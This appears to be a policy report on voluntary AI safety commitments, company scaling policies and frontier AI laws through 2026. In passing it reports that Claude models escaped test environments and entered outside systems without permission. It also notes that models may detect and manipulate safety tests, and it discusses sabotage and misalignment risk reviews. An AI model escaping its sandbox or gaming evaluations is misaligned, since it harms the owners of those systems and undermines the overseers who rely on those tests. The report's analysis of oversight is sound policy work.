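| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |

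### The eight commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, which also launched in July 2023, did not sign.

The companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a trained model, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four commitments were to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models could and could not do, study risks to society, and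 apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they didn't apply to a new model that was slightly weaker. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most powerful model. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

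The White House created no system to check whether companies kept their pledges. A company that lied to the public about its safety work might have broken consumer protection law, but there is no sign that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, brought a case over these pledges.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it had a program to detect threats from insiders, and whether it gave access only to staff who needed it.

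Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only material that a company had itself published by December 31, 2024, not leaks or press reports.

Wang and colleagues found an average score of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent (4 points). Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. No other company scored above 53 percent.

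Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but only 17 matches the individual scores.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two of the three points, and only Anthropic described a program for detecting insider threats.

Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent, with eight companies at zero. This surprised the researchers, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. But reporting what a model can do also helps to sell it, and all 16 companies did so.

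### Silence, inaction and early signers

A low score in this study may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but didn't disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have a good reason to disclose little about how they guard model weights, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

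Some of the zeros are less serious than they look. Several signers mostly use other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect, and Meta had published the weights of its main models for anyone to download.

Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on identifying AI-generated sound and images, but many received full marks because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a useful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

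The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups were scored more than 15 months after signing, so the first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven were already working in ways that better fitted the commitments.

Six of the first seven companies to sign belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Those six had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent; its founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024. Signing early may matter much less than being a large developer with a safety staff and a reputation to protect. Studies of Responsible Care also had difficulty separating the effect of joining the code from existing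 differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't.

The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 got the same credit as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers of any future pledge publish a report six months later, partly to show which actions they would not have taken without it.

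### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul. The first 16 signers included every leading American developer, among them xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Apple did not sign, nor did DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the Chinese developers whose models later competed most strongly with American ones.

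Each signer promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level of risk from a model that it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below that level. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. This was a much stronger promise than any in the 2023 commitments, although each company chose its own thresholds.

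At least 12 of the 20 signers have published a framework, the same total Williams and Freund give for the industry. Three came before the summit, from Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google four days before the Seoul announcement. Naver and Magic followed later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris deadline, and Nvidia has one too. Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and 01.AI were among the signers that missed the deadline.

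The rush in February is the best evidence that any of these pledges affected what companies did, because six companies are very unlikely to have finished their frameworks within days of one another by chance. The promise named a document and a date, so anyone could see who had kept it. That wasn't possible with the 2023 signers' promise to "empower" their safety staff, because nobody could say when a company had done enough.

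xAI met the publication deadline with a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it missed that date and finished the revision in August 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency. Google said it was honoring them. The British government, which had helped arrange the commitments, had no procedure for deciding who was right and imposed no penalty.

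### The accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were under pressure to explain why their models had broken into other people's computers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

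The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had joined both earlier rounds but did not sign this time, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. He sent a draft to the other guests, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win their support. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) was the first to report Zuckerberg's part.

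The signers agreed to four layers of control. First, each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and would keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team would then check that these controls were working, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check again. Finally, an independent board committee would receive the results and see that the company fixed any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

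The deal is fewer than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Parts of it were not new. OpenAI's board, for example, has had an independent safety committee since 2024. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, took on the same duties as companies that mainly train models, although Wang and colleagues had advised governments to tailor commitments to each company's role.

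Some reports, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is almost certainly the same document, because Duball describes the same six signers, White House meeting and four points, and quotes the same phrase about "robust internal controls".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Central Intelligence Agency as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act on a broken promise to the public. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have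 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Deadlines for auditors and controls

That committee became the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

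The accord had set no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3, after the task force met with the six signers. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee.

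These pledges are still voluntary, but the dates make them easier to check, as the Paris deadline did for the safety frameworks. The companies have until the end of December to hire an auditor, and a company that has none on January 1 will find that hard to explain. Hiring an auditor on time does not guarantee a good audit, however, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

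The standards auditors will apply may also be undemanding. If "minimum internal standards" means each company writes its own, a company could pass by setting modest ones. Outside audits in the chemical industry had a similar limitation, and they had no discernible effect on pollution or accidents. AI auditors will also send their findings to a committee of the company's board. Unless the company shares the findings, customers, insurers and rivals will have no reason to treat a badly run company differently from a careful one.

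### A proposed standards body

An industry body that tested every company's models by the same method would remove some of these weaknesses. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, which would test advanced models before their release, according to a CNN report summarized in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July, before the month's public arguments over slowing AI development.

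Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them, and can fine or expel violators. FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. A federal agency also supervises FINRA's work. An AI body without such legal backing would have little more power over its members than the American chemical association had.

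Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, made a similar point to Rubio-Licht. Outside testers can find flaws, she said, but cannot change what companies do unless other measures support them. She wants common ways of measuring risk, a channel for telling outsiders about failed tests, a duty to fix what testers find, and clear rules on who is responsible for what. Without these, she warned, testing could become "a checkbox exercise".

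Companies could agree among themselves on measurements and reporting, but a duty to fix a dangerous model or keep it off the market is harder to agree on. A company that disliked a verdict could leave the agreement, and antitrust law would limit how the others could respond. In September, Musk suggested that American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this and a strong incentive to look for faults, but they may exaggerate what they find, and each company would have to let competitors examine an unreleased product.

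OpenAI has also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process.

### Speed against enforcement

The 2026 accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier AI. Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them.

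Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues observe that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can aim for safety itself rather than minimizing their legal risk. The same commitment can also apply in countries with very different legal systems, as the list of Seoul signers shows. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Londono calls the 2026 agreement "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

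The argument from speed is stronger for the first pledge than for the third. In July 2023 governments knew little about these models, and a hasty law could have done harm. By 2026 they had three years of published frameworks and test results to draw on, and California had already passed a law. Trump's point about complexity is also hard to reconcile with the accord, because the signers agreed to let outside auditors examine their controls.

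When compliance is optional, Wang and colleagues write, companies may decline to join, join and do nothing, carry out only part of what they promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can verify. The public may also believe that a company has taken serious precautions when it has changed nothing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race would reduce the risks.

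A pledge may also postpone a law, as in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in its absence. The signers wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, records two opposite readings of the accord. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act two weeks before it signed the accord, which suggests that at least one signer was not simply trying to prevent federal legislation.

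None of the three rounds shows whether companies will restrain themselves when restraint is expensive. An auditor's fee is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the signers of the 2026 accord gave up little, and Microsoft and Amazon gained little by staying out. Only the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model could require a company to give up a major product, and it applies only if the company itself judges the danger intolerable.

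## AI developers' own promises to stop at danger thresholds

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic made a stricter promise without waiting for any other company. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from April 2026, quotes this commitment.

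### Safety levels and early revisions

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and a model that reached a capability threshold required the next level. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. It says it expected that a company might be unable to meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

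In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The main new safeguard was software that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to develop this software, and that the cost was reasonable. So the promise did affect the company's actions when it called for a new level of safeguards.

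Anthropic also loosened the policy in smaller ways, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it began allowing six months of accumulated improvements between full rounds of testing, instead of three, and dropped a fixed safety margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold. In the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that its security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the larger danger was many users getting around its safeguards. That may be right, but when a company changes a standard in the month it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company made a sensible correction or couldn't meet the original standard.

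### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.4, from July 8, keeps the same structure and begins with four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work and make a later catastrophe more likely. The last covers the automation of AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, then recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry.

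Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry are similar for known weapons, because the company will keep its ASL-3 safeguards and expects them to meet the industry standard. They differ more for new weapons. Anthropic plans to extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats, but it recommends that the industry show that even well-funded attackers could not gain much from a model, including by stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had itself committed to SL4 security under its old policy.

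Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it grades itself. They include keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage. Another is for its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try. The company says it will try not to lower a goal just because it is falling short. But the goals are "not hard commitments", and missing one would embarrass the company but would not stop any training.

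Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the overall risk from its models and explaining whether their benefits justify it. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk and still go ahead, partly because other developers would impose much of that risk anyway. In that case, Anthropic must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

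The old policy called for a pause in that situation, but the new one has a procedure for continuing. Williams and Freund doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would provoke anything like the reaction a pause would.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' behavior would change what Anthropic does. Two of them depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

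| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors are well safeguarded | Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safeguards | Yes, until it does |
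| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's threshold for a highly capable model is very high. The company would have to find that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

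Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set this threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The company redefined the threshold in April and again in July. It now says that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch runaway acceleration, but it lets the company automate much of its research before either promise of delay applies.

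Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to a highly capable model, and one competitor is careful while the other is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay as the leader because it is not clearly ahead. The second promise does not apply either, because the careless competitor is not well safeguarded. At most, Anthropic would have to try to copy any affordable safeguard that the careful company had and it lacked. Anthropic's promises therefore would not require it to delay in a close race like this one, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that developers will cut safety most.

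Anthropic also doesn't have to delay if it lacks information about its competitors, because the policy requires a delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about them. Its leaders decide whether to pause in other cases. Since April the policy has stated that the company may do so, and it says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### How well the stated reason holds up

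Anthropic dropped its promise because it feared falling behind less careful developers, which it admits "has not yet arisen". Its experience up to February 2026 gives little support to that fear. The company had adopted ASL-3 safeguards on its own, and in April Mowshowitz described it as arguably in the lead. But ASL-3 was a much smaller burden than a long halt, so this success is little evidence of how burdensome the higher levels would have been.

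To show how hard those levels would be to reach, Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". SL5 is an extreme example, since Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. But if the later levels had required SL5, a company that kept its promise would have had to stop until governments helped, possibly for years.

Anthropic's old policy also had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

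So the old policy already dealt with the problem that Anthropic gave as its main reason for rewriting it. Mowshowitz points out that the new version goes further, because it lets Anthropic be the first to reach a threshold without the recommended safeguards. The behavior of rivals explains why a promise to pause might need an exception, but not why Anthropic widened the exception before any rival's actions required it.

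Another argument for the change is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on any prediction about competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have led to very expensive safeguards or a halt, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund add that the escape clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

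The new policy reduces this temptation to understate risk, because Anthropic can acknowledge high risk in a Risk Report without triggering a pause. But Anthropic can still defend a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The company also has a reason to avoid calling a model highly capable, because that could trigger a delay or a mandatory outside review.

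### An honest revision or a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think it was better than the alternatives. They believe Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so keeping the promise on paper would have misled people. Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing the promise in advance was more honest than quietly breaking it when releasing a model. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers and is among the company's harshest critics, also agrees. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it.

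Critics complain that Anthropic benefited from a promise it wasn't prepared to keep. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also produced a written exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a skeptic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. After Anthropic changed the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it drew clear lines, and had not claimed that they would never move.

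Habryka's account of his private conversations is one person's recollection, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely supports it. Thomas wrote that many employees, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He also disclosed that, from January 2025, staff had access to early discussions of a policy like version 3. Outsiders therefore relied for about a year on a promise that people inside the company were already thinking of replacing.

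Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, argues that the promise helped Anthropic dismiss critics and recruit people worried about safety. He says the company also used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepts that it played some part in recruitment but disagrees about regulation. He says the company hoped to show that such commitments worked so that governments could make them law. Both could be right, because a policy meant as a model for legislation can still make legislation seem less urgent.

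Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and said it remained committed to matching competitors that were "transparently doing the right thing". Mowshowitz objects to the word "committed". He thinks only the fear of public anger enforced the old promise, and that Karnofsky treated that anger as a reason to avoid firm promises. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at a significant cost. Anthropic's delays in late 2026 have begun to make that test relevant.

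The loss of trust damages Anthropic's reputation and gives competitors less reason to believe its remaining promises to delay, so they have less reason to hold back in return. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously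 said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

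As written, this promise is stronger than Anthropic's current one. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards as they are if it can't find out what a rival is doing, while Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation. But OpenAI's promise still depends on its leaders, who can reject the advice of the internal group that reviews its safeguards.

In August 2026 OpenAI faced a test of its promise to pause, which Anthropic had avoided by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's framework had committed the company to pausing in that case. OpenAI slowed its training, stopping some of it for a time, and moved work on Astra into more secure computing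 environments. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, but many others stayed on hold. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new controls were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

On the same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical designation on September 1.

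The rules that followed are organized by stage of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says the company should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this standard practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how to contain models during research, test and monitor them while staff use them, and guard against misuse after release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. A review at every stage could catch dangers that a list of thresholds leaves out, but it gives outsiders no clear point at which they can say the company should have stopped.

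The February rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed its references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund observed, and version 3.4 has no cybersecurity threshold. Yet in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic restricted access to the model, though no cybersecurity threshold in its policy required it to.

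Both companies now describe their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit laws in California and Europe, and said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those laws. Anthropic's legal document covers harms as small as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while its Responsible Scaling Policy covers threats to human survival or global stability. This separation makes it easier to see which promises are voluntary, and perhaps easier for a company to weaken them without changing how it meets its legal duties.

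### Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Safety Index

Google DeepMind and Meta updated their frameworks in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind's framework covers misuse (including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), AI research, and models that don't behave as intended. Meta's covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, and it defines three levels of risk. At the highest level, continuing to develop the model could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

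The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares these policies with those of seven other companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. They relied mainly on public documents and also used survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

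| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

(One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but a score of 2.28 falls just short of that grade.)

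The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as they neared a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had retreated from its own. Another blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

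The dates only partly support that accusation. OpenAI can't have copied Anthropic's revision, because it added its clause about rivals earlier, in April 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta published their current versions after the revision, which fits the fear that others would follow Anthropic, but they could have had their own reasons.

These four companies also have the four highest overall grades. Four of the other five have no published framework of their own, so they have no pledge to pause that they could weaken. Counting retreats therefore makes the companies that promised most look worst, and the grades partly correct for this. Both the count and the grades depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute says it cannot independently verify their claims. The grades also don't cover how OpenAI handled Astra, because of the June cut-off.

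Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, goes further in a comment on the Future of Life Institute website. He says companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates the change at Anthropic. Under its policy, the company can release a model it considers dangerous only after explaining why, and it can still decide to stop.

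### What an outside reviewer could confirm

In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The public has to take much of such a report on trust. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if a report on a highly capable model omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see nearly everything omitted from the public version.

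In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

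Sabotage by AI systems may be even harder to rule out. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer can at first rely heavily on the argument that its models are not capable enough to do serious harm. That argument will weaken as the models improve, and the developer will then need other evidence, such as close monitoring and tests showing that the models are not inclined to deceive people. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate those tests.

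The difficulty of assessing risk is also a problem for Anthropic's promise to delay if all its competitors are well safeguarded. Anthropic could not determine how much biological risk its own models posed, even with full access to them. To apply the promise, it would need strong evidence about every competitor close to a highly capable model, and it has no right to inspect any of them.

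## Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety plans

AI companies have no right to inspect one another, but since January 2026 California has been able to take a large developer to court for breaking its own safety plan. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, but each company decides what its framework promises. In analyzing the bill, a California State Assembly committee noted that it set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The legal minimum therefore differs between companies, and each can raise or lower its own.

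### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table follows the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

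| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Yes | Yes, including a summary of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Maximum fine | None specified | $1 million per violation |

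A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

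The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. A company could comply by describing a very modest approach to each. It may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations.

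*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials ways to check their claims. The provisions for checking are the weaker part. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In August 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

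### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus among states on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

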